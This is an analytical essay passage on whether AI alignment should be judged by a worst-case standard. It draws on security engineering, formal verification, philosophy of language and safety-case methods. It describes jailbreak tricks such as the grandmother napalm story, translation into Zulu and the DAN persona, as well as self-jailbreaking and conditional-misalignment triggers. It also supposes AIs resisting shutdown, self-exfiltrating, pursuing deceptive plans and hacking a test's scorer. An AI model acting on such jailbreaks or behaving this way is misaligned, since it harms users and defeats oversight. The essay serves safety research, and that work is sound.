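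The team had hoped for a system that never let an injury through, and later said its first announcement had been too positive. In about 40 minutes, one researcher used the tool to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass.

All the classifiers failed the worst-case standard, but the time needed to break them showed which were better. This is a problem for step 3, because a search for the worst input can distinguish between systems even if it eventually breaks all of them.

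The experiment also gives the objection some support. Redwood thought that many of the failures happened because a small model did not understand what it read, and that even a model "trying its best" might have failed in the same way. The team suggested studying catastrophes that require competence, such as breaking into a data centre and feeding its operators false readings. A system can avoid those by not attempting them, so a worst-case standard limited to such acts might be easier to meet. Still, giving a useful answer to a request for a weapon also requires competence, and people have talked assistants into giving harmful answers that the assistants could have refused to give.

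### Accepting the verdict

Some people accept that every current system fails the worst-case standard and conclude that they are all misaligned. If every rope in a shop snaps under a climber's weight, the climber should stay on the ground, though the ropes may still be fine for tying up parcels. Similarly, if no AI system behaves acceptably on every input, that could be a good reason not to give any of them great power, even if they are safe enough for drafting letters.

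Much of the argument here comes from Yudkowsky's writing on security. He takes the term "security mindset" from Bruce Schneier's *The Security Mindset* (2008). Schneier once opened a toy ant farm and found a card to mail to the company, which would then send the ants. He noticed that the company would send live ants to any address written on the card, and good security professionals notice such things everywhere.

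Yudkowsky's dialogue calls this skill of imagining attacks "ordinary paranoia", and describes a deeper skill of removing assumptions. An ordinary paranoid worries that someone will steal the file of users' passwords, so they encrypt the file and hide the key elsewhere. But the computer can still decrypt the file, and an attacker may trick it into doing so. It is better to store only a *one-way hash* of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can check against but cannot turn back into the password. The system's security then no longer depends on the assumption that the file stays secret. Training a model to refuse each new jailbreak as it appears looks a lot like ordinary paranoia.

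The dialogue also gives a reason to care about inputs that make a system fail, even if nobody would ever exploit them. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, treat any bug that might crash the system as critical, even if they see no way to steal data with it. Such a bug shows that the system doesn't work as they believed, so they can't be sure what else it might do.

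This works less well for language models. OpenBSD's programmers can say what each part of their code should do, so a crash contradicts something they believed. Developers of an assistant already expect some jailbreaks to succeed, so another one contradicts little of what they believe. On Yudkowsky's view, though, lacking a solid account of why their system is safe is itself a serious problem.

One character in the dialogue asks whether the extra effort is worthwhile, since attackers often break even carefully designed operating systems. The security expert replies that people with the right mindset sometimes fail, but people without it always fail if the system is at all complex. The mindset gives people "a chance that your system takes longer than 24 hours to break". The dialogue has no figures for this, but the reasoning doesn't depend on anyone ever meeting the standard.

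Yudkowsky applied the same thinking to power in Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a page last updated in 2016. The test asks what an AI would do if it suddenly knew everything and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the answer is a catastrophe, only a lack of knowledge or ability keeps the AI from hurting its designers. Yudkowsky compares this to a bug that would make a rocket's engines explode whenever four planets lined up. NASA would fix the bug even if no such alignment were due for a century.

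An AI could pass this test by stopping, for example by pausing whenever it gained a new ability and waiting for a programmer to approve its use. Unlike a chatbot that refuses everything, it would keep working in ordinary conditions. But it would have to recognise when conditions were no longer ordinary, and learned systems often fail to do this.

One commenter on the page thought it would be ambitious to demand safety even if one part of an AI system became all-knowing and the other parts did not. The commenter didn't expect such large gaps to open unnoticed in normal operation. Yudkowsky answered that the system should detect the gap and limit the stronger part or shut down. The commenter was relying on a forecast about how AI will develop, and the test is meant to avoid relying on such forecasts.

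Any input that makes an AI system fail is more dangerous when the system has more power. A stranger who jailbreaks an assistant today might get a harmful recipe, but a stranger who jailbreaks an assistant in charge of a power grid could turn off the electricity. This is a strong argument for withholding such power from systems that people can still jailbreak. It doesn't settle whether to call them misaligned, since you can also refuse to let an officer launch a missile alone while thinking that officer entirely loyal.

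### Programs with no failing inputs

For some narrow properties, software already meets the worst-case standard. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel (the central program that controls access to a computer's memory and hardware). In 2009 a team in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code behave as a formal description requires, whatever input they receive. The team assumed that the compiler and the hardware work correctly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) puts the effort at 20 person-years.

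In October 2026, Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Volunteers and companies had been testing these libraries by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any crash it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of the points where fuzzing tools feed in data. For each one, they show that the compiled program will exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash or a memory error. The guarantee holds for a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux.

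The number of possible inputs of that size has over 150 million digits, so fuzzing could only ever check a trivial share of them. The proofs cover all of them, including any that an attacker might look for. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

So some complex systems can meet a worst-case standard. But "does not crash" is a precise property, and a much weaker one than "behaves acceptably". A library that never crashes may still decode a picture wrongly. Wayne (2026) writes in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify!" TLA+ is a language for describing how a system moves from one state to another. It is easy to state in TLA+ that no more than one traffic light is ever green, but nobody knows how to state in any formal language that an assistant's advice is never harmful.

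Making proofs easier to produce doesn't remove this difficulty. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI does more of the proving, the bottleneck moves to writing the specification and choosing the right model of the system. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying so. But a proof does cover only the specification and the model it is based on.

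### Extending the guarantees to AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending such guarantees to AI systems. They argue that testing can't provide enough confidence in dangerous settings. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, for example, and users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

Their proposal has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover how vehicles and pedestrians move, and the specification might include traffic rules and a ban on collisions.

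People are the hardest part of such a world to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model can list everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do, and that the verifier can then check that the system is safe in every case. This reintroduces the worst-case standard, but applies it to people's actions instead of a chatbot's prompts.

A proof of this kind is only as good as its world model. Suppose the model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step. Then a specification proved for $n$ steps will hold in reality with a probability of at least

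$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If $\varepsilon$, the chance of failure at each step, is one in a million, the chance of no failure is 99% over 10,000 steps but only 37% over a million. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to doubts about world models by arguing that every safety strategy relies on some assumptions about the world, and that their approach at least makes them explicit. They add that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, accurate enough models of the world must be possible.

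The specification is a bigger obstacle, as they acknowledge. Suppose we want to guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Advice to take up running helps most people but could kill someone with an undiagnosed heart condition, so whether advice is harmful can depend on facts that nobody in the conversation knows. We could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

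One option they discuss is to write the specification in formal logic but let a neural network decide which situations fall under a concept such as "harm". The network would be a learned classifier, like the one Redwood tried to protect, and it might well misclassify some inputs too. An attacker would only need to find a harmful action that the network classifies as harmless, and the system could then cause harm even though the proof was valid.

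The worst-case standard is more promising for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a specification for automated medical research could limit how dangerous the molecules it identifies may be, which does not require a general definition of harm. Even this needs data about living cells, because toxicity doesn't follow from the laws of physics alone. The standard is therefore achievable where people can say exactly what must never happen. For a general assistant, defining acceptable behavior is as much an obstacle as covering every possible input.

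### Whether "aligned" is an absolute term

Part of the dispute is about language, and philosophers have had a similar dispute about the word "flat". In *Ignorance* (1975), Peter Unger argued that "flat" is an absolute term, so a flat surface has no bumps or curves. A desk is flatter than a pavement, so the pavement isn't really flat. A polished sheet of glass is flatter than the desk, and even the glass has bumps under a microscope. Unger concluded that hardly anything is flat, if anything is. He argued in the same way that hardly anyone is ever certain of anything, and hence that people know almost nothing.

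If "aligned" is also an absolute term, it means having no tendency to misbehave at all, and a single failing input shows that a system isn't aligned. This reading is compatible with people calling one model "more aligned" than another. For Unger, "flatter" means closer to being flat, and "more aligned" could mean closer to being aligned. Step 3 would still fail on this reading, because we can still use a standard that no system meets to judge which of two systems comes closer to it.

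David Lewis replied to Unger in a 1979 paper, *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, arguing that standards of precision shift with the conversation. "France is hexagonal" is true enough for many purposes, but not for a mapmaker. When cyclists call a pavement flat, they are right by the standards of their conversation. Someone who then brings up the desk raises the standards. The pavement isn't flat by the new standards, but this doesn't show that the cyclists said anything false.

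Lewis's account helps the objection's proponents. Two parents who call a homework assistant aligned may be right by the standards of their conversation. If a critic then makes the assistant misbehave with ten words of gibberish, the critic has changed the standard and hasn't shown that the parents were wrong. Defining alignment by what a system tries to do also fits Lewis better than Unger, since someone can try to help and still make mistakes. "Secure against every attacker", by contrast, is much closer to an absolute term.

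But Lewis's account does not make the lower standard right for every purpose. A floor can be a millimetre out and still be flat enough for a table. A flat mirror for a precision instrument may have to be accurate to less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, and its maker can't excuse a bump by pointing out that nothing is perfectly flat. Similarly, if a developer calls an assistant aligned because it is good at homework, that label is not a reason to let it run a power grid.

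Lewis also noticed that standards are easier to raise than to lower. Raising them seems commendable even when it interferes with the discussion. This may be why a critic who finds a bizarre input that makes an assistant fail often seems to win the argument, even if the question was only whether the assistant is good enough for everyday use. It is harder to win this way when the claim specifies what the assistant is for. A bizarre input barely weakens the claim that an assistant is aligned enough to draft emails, but it is a fair test of the claim that one is aligned enough to run a power grid.

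## Which inputs and which failures should count

The worst-case standard might survive the objection if "every input" covered less. As first stated, it requires the set of failing inputs, $F$, to be empty. A narrower version picks out the inputs that matter, $M$, and the inputs that cause a kind of failure that matters, $F^*$, and requires only that the two sets have nothing in common:

$$F^* \cap M = \emptyset.$$

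The hypothetical assistant that gives out a recipe after ten words of gibberish fails the original standard, but it passes the restricted one if nobody will ever type those words or if that kind of failure doesn't count. But anyone free to choose $M$ and $F^*$ can make any system pass, so each restriction needs a better reason than that it lets the system pass.

### Inputs that the system will meet

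The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that only the inputs an AI actually receives should count. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training leaves AI systems with a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce good behaviour in training, and that a superintelligent system with such drives would take over and create a world worthless to humans.

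Carlsmith finds the strange drives plausible, but they imply only that the AI will do something odd on some inputs. Arguing that this leads to catastrophe requires showing that the AI behaves dangerously, not just oddly, on inputs it actually encounters.

Carlsmith is mainly concerned with "dangerous inputs", which he defines in *Giving AIs safe motivations* as situations where an AI could succeed at going rogue, for instance by resisting shutdown or seizing power. On the dangerous inputs that the AI is "in fact exposed to", he requires it either to follow its instructions or to fail in some way short of catastrophe. For example, an AI would meet this requirement if it had the chance to copy itself to an outside server but recited poetry instead.

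He compares this to image classifiers, which mislabel altered pictures that people read correctly. They evidently don't see as we do, yet he thinks they are reliable enough for real use, even on kinds of pictures that were not in their training data. People also differ from one another. Suppose Bob and Sally both care about honesty but would disagree about what it requires in a few outlandish cases. If you trust Sally in some unusual situation, the small difference between them gives you little reason to distrust Bob. Similarly, an AI might have learned "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it elsewhere, and still be honest wherever it matters.

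How accurate an AI's concept must be depends on what the AI does with it. Picking out the cats in unfamiliar photographs requires a decent concept of a cat, but producing the most catlike image possible requires a much better one, because searching for an extreme tends to turn up cases the concept gets wrong. Carlsmith hopes that an AI could use honesty as a filter, rejecting dishonest actions and choosing among the rest on other grounds. He presents this as an intuition and says he would like to see rigorous arguments about how easily such filters break.

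Carlsmith's restriction is stricter than the average-case standard, because a rare input counts in full if it occurs even once. It is close to Redwood's aim of no catastrophic failure in deployment and has the same drawback. Nobody knows in advance which inputs will occur, so developers have to forecast them, and two things can make the forecast wrong.

Attackers choose inputs because the system fails on them. The comparison with image classifiers is weakest here, because people don't choose ordinary photographs to mislead a classifier. How much a standard leaves out by restricting which inputs count therefore depends on which failures attackers can find with the resources they have.

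The AI's own search can also make a rare failure likely. Suppose a company tells an AI to raise profits without deceiving anyone, and one possible plan in a million is deceptive in a way that the AI's concept of honesty misses. If the AI considers ten plans, the chance that at least one is deceptive in this way is about one in 100,000. If it considers ten million, the chance is 99.995%, and if deception raises profits, the AI will probably rank a deceptive plan highest. Alignment researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem, because when developers block one route to a goal, a good enough search finds the next one. Carlsmith agrees that the problem is real and thinks it is worst when an AI has a great many routes to power.

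Yudkowsky and Soares argue more broadly that today's systems may only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, but a superintelligence would meet them constantly because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith replies that the difference from training need not be so large. Developers could make an AI more capable only while it has no dangerous options, then test it at that fixed level before giving it any. They could also keep training it on a random sample of its real work, so that the unchecked cases would not differ systematically from the checked ones.

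Both proposals aim to control $M$ instead of predicting it. That seems the right approach, but they demand a lot from developers. The second works only if the people or systems checking the sample can tell good work from bad. Carlsmith also hopes that if a few copies of an AI went rogue on very strange inputs, the many others could help deal with them. That is reasonable for accidents but less so for attacks, which can make many copies go rogue at once. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange drives to turn down chances to gain power, and wants developers to find an alternative as soon as they can.

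### Failures that reveal the system's own aims

Another restriction concerns the kind of failure. Suppose a tester takes an innocent prompt and tries paraphrases and synonyms until one version makes the model do something harmful. In a forum discussion of such searches, someone asked why the result would be unrealistic if all the paraphrases are natural English. Geoffrey Irving answered that it is a real jailbreak but may be weak evidence that the model intends harm. The result is a reason to reject the model if we are willing to reject every model that people can jailbreak, but a false alarm if we want to accept models that mean well but can still be jailbroken.

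To avoid false alarms, testers need to define which bad contexts are not jailbreaks. Irving thinks this distinction is sensible but concedes that it is hard to define. Alex Turner, who had objected to any definition that a single bad context could violate, offered a definition based on what the model does next.

A model's next output may be good, bad or neither, depending on the context. Each output becomes part of the next context, so the context changes as the model writes. A model that produces one bad output may return to producing good ones. Turner was concerned about a model that produces one bad output after another, as an AI would while carrying out a plan to take over.

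A simplified calculation shows what this definition captures. Divide the model's activity into steps, treat grey steps as blue, and let $q$ be the chance that another red step follows a red one. Runs of red steps then have an average length of

$$\frac{1}{1-q},$$

which is two steps if $q$ is 0.5 and a hundred if $q$ is 0.99. The second model is clearly more dangerous once it has gone wrong. But $q$ has nothing to do with how it went wrong, and Turner granted that his picture might still include jailbreaks.

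Irving thought it probably would. He expected that some strong jailbreaks would throw a well-meaning model into a lasting red region. That could cause a catastrophe, and he wanted to prevent it, but he saw a separate question in whether the model would end up there "of its own accord" when nobody had chosen the inputs to cause harm. In the simplified model, this is a second number, $r$, the chance that a blue step leads to a red one in ordinary use. Over a long period the share of red steps is

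$$\frac{r}{r + 1 - q}.$$

If $r$ is one in a million, the share is about two in a million when $q$ is 0.5 and one in ten thousand when $q$ is 0.99. A successful jailbreak puts the model straight into the red region, so an observer may learn something about $q$ from it but learns very little about $r$. (Real models are messier, because the next step depends on the whole conversation and not only on the last step.)

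Irving had no definition of the inputs to go with this and asked Turner whether he had seen a good one. Another reader suggested considering only plausible inputs, as judged by *perplexity*, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. This would exclude the ten words of gibberish but still allow a well-written lie. It would also exclude some innocent inputs that an AI agent might come across in ordinary work, such as a corrupted log file.

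Perplexity can't fully capture Irving's distinction because it depends only on the text, while the distinction depends partly on how someone arrived at the text. A worried parent and a poisoner could type the same question about a household chemical. If the poisoner found the wording by trying a thousand versions, the model's answer is weak evidence of what it tends to do, though the same answer to the parent would be strong evidence. A tester who sees only the two identical transcripts can't tell these cases apart. Testers can, however, record how many versions they tried before finding each failure, and count the failures that took very few.

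### Inputs that the system would seek out

Turner argued in 2022 that an agent's values can fail on some inputs without much harm, because the agent won't go looking for those inputs. In his example, a mother whose son has been goofing off at school can make him care about working hard and behaving well, or she can make him care, extremely strongly, about doing whatever she would *evaluate* as working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the first result "value-child" and the second "evaluation-child".

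Evaluation-child looks for the plan that his mother would rate highest. She may rate some plans too highly, perhaps because she finds the gym teacher attractive and overrates any plan that involves him. Her mistakes matter more as the boy considers more plans. If a million plans are equally good and her ratings contain random, normally distributed errors, she will overrate the top plan by nearly five standard deviations on average, compared with about one and a half for ten plans. To make evaluation-child work hard however clever he becomes, she would have to judge every plan he could imagine without seriously overrating any. Turner thinks this worst-case standard is hopeless.

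Value-child doesn't need a perfect judge, because his concern for hard work affects which plans he thinks of, and he has no reason to look for a plan that would fool him into believing he was working hard. Turner says that values steer the search and are not what it optimises against. His example is an AI that wants to make diamonds. It could in principle simulate a hostile superintelligence that talks it into a worthless scheme, but it wouldn't start, because it would predict that doing so leads to few diamonds.

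Two of Turner's other examples come closer to the objection. One is a man who is kind except in a particular holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If he knows this about himself, he will stay away from the house and try to change. The other is a person with an extra value that takes over only when somebody shows them a certain QR code. Turner expects this person's life would probably turn out much the same. Both people would fail on some inputs, but Turner's point is that their other values lead them away from those inputs.

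That is a good reason not to judge an agent by whether such inputs exist. But Turner's argument works only if the man knows about the house and nobody drives him there. It covers only the inputs an agent chooses for itself, so it doesn't help if a stranger who learns about the QR code prints it on a T-shirt.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah raised the separate problem of how value-child got his values. His mother might instead have produced an "almost-value-child", who values doing challenging things that require hard work, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, developers who reward an AI for making diamonds might sometimes reward it for pictures of diamonds, or for making pretty, transparent rocks. The AI might then fill the universe with clear quartz. It would have no reason to avoid this plan, because the plan would succeed by the AI's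 own values.

Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. Someone who loves candy has thousands of small habits related to candy, and would still love it without the habit of salivating at the word. Shah answered that he was worried about values that were wrong, not values that were right but incomplete. He also doubted that the two children were as different as Turner supposed. An AI with a huge fleet of diamond factories would look for tiny savings, and one of these might introduce impurities that make it unclear whether the stones are still diamonds. By searching for cheaper methods, the AI is in effect also searching for places where its concept of a diamond is vague or wrong.

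Another participant pointed out that developers could give either child the wrong values, and that evaluation-child is also driven to exploit his judge. That seems right. Turner's argument gives a reason to prefer one design over another, but developers still have to get the values close enough.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought that Turner had only moved the conflict "off-stage". Suppose a programmer wants diamonds and the AI's idea of a diamond differs from the programmer's. The AI comes up with what it regards as a brilliant new way to make them. The programmer regards the same plan as the exploitation of a loophole. The AI hasn't tricked itself, so nothing looks adversarial until the programmer comes back into the picture. (Byrnes also took Turner to be attacking only simple evaluators that never change. After they talked, Turner put much of the disagreement down to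 his own unclear writing and explained that he meant agents for which the evaluator's score is the main or only thing they pursue.)

Because of Byrnes's point, this restriction can't be used to show that a system is aligned. The worst-case standard counts failures by what developers and users legitimately want, whereas an agent avoids what it regards as failures, and the two agree only to the extent that the agent is already aligned. The restriction is more useful for showing that a system is misaligned, because harm in situations the system sought out is much stronger evidence of its aims than harm in situations an attacker led it into.

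### Whether jailbroken models know better

These restrictions mostly rest on the view that jailbreaks are weak evidence about what a model is trying to do. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, the early-2026 post that considers only flagrant requests, argues the opposite. Its author lists tricks that have worked: translating the request into Zulu or Scots Gaelic, putting it in the past tense, encoding it, embedding it in a data file, or escalating over many turns. On this view, anyone who understands that they shouldn't help people cause harm would see that a nerve-agent recipe is just as harmful in Zulu. The author rejects the explanation that the models merely lack robustness, because they seem to know the rule and break it anyway.

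One reader replied that being fooled doesn't make an agent bad, and mentioned *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a child destroys an alien planet because adults have told him the battle is a simulation. Another objected that the child has a false belief, while jailbroken models, by the post's account, do not. We would call someone unethical if talk alone persuaded them to commit a murder they fully understood to be wrong.

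A third reader thought that many jailbreaks do work by deception. In a well-known one, the user says that their late grandmother used to sing them to sleep with the recipe for napalm, and asks to hear it again. If the story were true, the user would already know the recipe, and repeating it would comfort them and do no further harm. On this view, the assistant is "a sucker" with sound values, because it made a reasonable moral decision based on false information. The reader also took the success of such stories as a sign that assistants have learned some morality, since a moral excuse wouldn't work on a system that had none.

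One way to sort the cases is to ask whether helping would have been right if everything the user said were true. The grandmother story arguably passes this test, but a request in Zulu or in the past tense contains no false claim that would make it right to help. So deception can excuse the model's failure on only some of the tricks on the post's list. The two readers disagreed about how common each kind is, and one noted that existing collections of real jailbreaks could settle it. That reader also said that a carefully tuned jailbreak usually works much less well when paraphrased. If so, the story is often only part of what makes it succeed.

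In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery compared the internal activations that different types of jailbreak produce. They found evidence that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce the model's perception of how harmful a prompt is. A direction they extracted from the activations for one class of jailbreaks also helped to counter quite different classes, so many jailbreaks may exploit a common mechanism.

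This counts against the claim that models know better and comply anyway, because a model that no longer represents a request as harmful isn't knowingly breaking a rule. But that doesn't fully excuse the model. If changing the tense of a question stopped a chemist from noticing that it was about nerve gas, we wouldn't accuse the chemist of malice, but we still wouldn't trust them to work in a laboratory.

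Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that after harmless training in mathematics or programming, reasoning models use several strategies to get around their own safety training. One is to assume something innocent about the user or the situation and then treat the harmful request as acceptable. Nobody has lied to these models, so their compliance can't be excused as the result of deception.

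Another reply to the post is that answers to the "DAN" prompt don't come from the assistant. A language model can write as many different characters, or *personas*, and training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, the default. The DAN prompt gets the model to write as a different one. A commenter argued that only an agent with preferences can be aligned, and that each persona is such an agent while the model as a whole is not. Asking whether a language model is aligned would then be like asking whether the human race is left-handed. On this view, the assistant remains well-meaning even if DAN is not.

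The post's author accepted much of this but replied that what matters is whether the whole model is safe. Optimists about alignment have to believe both that a well-meaning persona is easy to train and that it is easy to make so dominant that users almost never encounter another. The author thought jailbreaks were strong evidence against the second belief and weak evidence against the first, and the commenter agreed that the second was "rather false".

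It would be odd to excuse a developer because a bad output came from the wrong persona. The company sells the whole model, and a user who invokes the "DAN" persona gets whatever the model then produces. Wolf and colleagues similarly describe a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved one. On either description, the useful question is how little prompting it takes to bring out the bad part.

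### When ordinary cues are enough

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialised set of examples, can make a model behave badly in general. For example, models fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment* and have proposed several remedies. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tests whether three of them remove the bad behaviour or only hide it.

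One remedy is to mix good examples in with the bad ones. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. They asked it general questions, 100 times each. None of the answers was misaligned when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

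They found the same pattern with other training data and other remedies, though the size of the effect varied a great deal:

| Model and training | Cue in the prompt | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversations | Format the answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code and then 10,000 harmless conversations | Format the answer as a Python string | Near zero | 0.41% |
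| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users had requested for teaching | The answer is for a class | Near zero | 7.1% |

The third remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look acceptable, so that the model doesn't learn it as a general habit. The team tried it on a data set that included 90 innocuous questions with answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Qureshi (2026) notes that such data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers to questions that used the same formatting as the training examples.

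The team then added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Most of the resulting models hardly ever called themselves Hitler without special instructions. With the training instruction restored, they did so nearly every time. Some also did so when told the opposite, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

These experiments were small, and the researchers put the bad examples in on purpose. Training the models on their own answers, or including written reasoning in the training data, weakened the effect in several tests. But developers use all three remedies, and someone who doesn't know which bad examples slipped into the training data is unlikely to guess the cue.

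Conditional misalignment is a hard case for anyone who wants to excuse failures on special inputs. The fishing question is fluent and innocent, real users will ask it, and nobody has lied to the model. The model may well have answered in a different persona, as Dubiński and colleagues suggest, but the user didn't ask for one. The failure therefore counts if we restrict the standard to inputs the system will receive, and it also counts under Irving's test, because it happens without an adversary.

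A failure triggered by the word "fishing" might not count if we considered only inputs that the system would seek out. Nothing in the experiments suggests that the model seeks out the word, which in this respect resembles Turner's QR code. But a model used by a company that sells boats would encounter the word often, so this restriction is too narrow to use alone.

An average-case standard could also miss the problem. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 concerns fishing, and the system fails in 5% of those and in no others. The overall failure rate is one in two million, which meets a standard of one in a million. At 100 million conversations a day, the system would still give about 50 bad answers daily, all to people asking about fishing.

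The objection to worst-case standards is about inputs that exist somewhere in a vast space of possible inputs, and it does not apply to failures that occur without an attacker. Suppose that AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into an outside company's systems, unprompted, to learn how the test was scored. The break-in would count as a failure under all three restrictions, because the agents would have met this situation in the course of their work, kept going over many bad steps, and looked for the way in themselves.

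## Security against attackers with limited resources

Security engineers approve systems that they know have failing inputs. A cipher's key is one such input, like the correct password in the earlier comparison, and engineers judge the cipher by how much work an outsider needs to find the key. The same approach gives a reply to the objection even if step 1 is true. Even if attackers with enough time can make every general AI system misbehave, some systems take far more effort than others, and people can measure that effort and set a minimum.

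### Ciphers, safes and smart cards

Cryptographers apply the bounded-attacker standard to keys, with computing time as the budget $t$. AES-128, one of the most widely used ciphers, has $2^{128}$ possible keys, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. An attacker testing a trillion keys a second would try about one in $10^{19}$ of them in a year.

A cipher can stop being secure without changing if searching through its possible keys becomes cheap enough. In 1977 the US government adopted DES, a cipher with about 72 quadrillion possible keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

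Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, rates safes by how long they resist attack. To earn the TL-30 rating, a safe must keep testers out for 30 minutes of working time. The testers have studied the design and use drills, grinders and other common tools. For a tougher rating, they also use cutting torches. A TL-30 safe can eventually be drilled open, so its owner also needs an alarm that brings someone within half an hour.

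Makers of smart cards and similar products can seek certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme. Evaluators score each attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. Roughly, a product passes at a given level if every attack that works on it scores above that level. As with the safe, the certificate means little to a buyer who doesn't know which attackers it covers.

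### What a failing input costs

Suppose one attempt in 100,000 gets a harmful answer out of an assistant, and each attempt costs $0.02. An attacker needs 100,000 attempts on average, so the expected cost is $2,000. If the company closes each account after 20 attempts and a new account costs $5, the attacker also needs about 5,000 accounts, which adds $25,000.

In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and costs $c$, and the company closes an account costing $b$ after every $k$ attempts, then

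$$\text{expected cost} = \frac{1}{p}\left(c + \frac{b}{k}\right).$$

The company has made the attack over 13 times as expensive without changing the assistant. The same inputs still make it fail, so there would be no improvement by the worst-case standard.

An average can mislead, though. Before the company closed any accounts, $20 bought 1,000 attempts and a 1% chance of success, so if a thousand people each spent $20, about ten would succeed. After the company began closing accounts, $20 bought only about 74 attempts, and the same thousand people would average less than one success in total.

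The $27,000 is also the cost of only the first discovery. If the attacker posts the successful prompt online, the next person can use it for two cents until the company notices and blocks it. Some of the cost depends on markets the company doesn't control. If criminals start selling stolen accounts for 50 cents, the extra $25,000 falls to $2,500.

### Stating the requirement

Judging whether $27,000 is enough requires a *threat model*, a statement of who may attack, with what resources, and what counts as success. For a chat assistant, it should cover the attacker's money, time, number of accounts and access to the model's weights. It should also separate skill at jailbreaking from skill in a subject such as microbiology, because a person who can't tell a sound laboratory protocol from a bad one gets less out of a patchy answer. Success might mean one forbidden answer or reliable answers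 to a long series of questions, and the price of the two can differ enormously.

The first of five steps in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* (2025), guidance from the British government's AI Security Institute, is to state what the safeguards have to achieve. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets the aim of showing that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low". The minimum standard from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, is that no "known or readily discoverable" version of certain common jailbreaks should reliably get help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. None of this wording requires a system to have no failing inputs, so the objection doesn't apply to it. But "tolerably" and "readily" are imprecise, and someone still has to decide what numbers they stand for.

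### From hours of effort to an estimate of risk

The Google DeepMind researchers propose to justify each release with a *safety case*, a term from other industries for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. It assumes that the attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer has to show that the expected harm stays below some threshold $T$.

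The developer has experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice attacker would need to ask. It then pays a *red team* to attack the system and try to get answers. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent getting around the safeguards. The members should be better at this than real novices, and they earn more if they succeed. They can take the requests in any order and buy jailbreaks on the black market, as an attacker could.

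Closing the testers' accounts would keep interrupting the test, so the developer measures that safeguard separately. Testers get a notice when they would have lost an account, and the software adds a penalty to their time. To set the penalty, another team measures how long it takes to get a new account despite identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't try.

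The developer then has to work out whether so many hours would put anyone off. Let $a$ be the number of attempts at causing the harm each year, $D$ the damage if one succeeds, $f(t)$ the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ the chance of success after time $t$. The expected harm per year is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

In this model, safeguards affect only $p$. If a novice makes $Q$ requests a day and needs $E(r)$ extra days to get $r$ of them past the safeguards, then progress that would take $r/Q$ days without safeguards takes $r/Q + E(r)$ days with them. The assistant's contribution to the risk is $R$ with the guarded assistant minus $R$ with no assistant.

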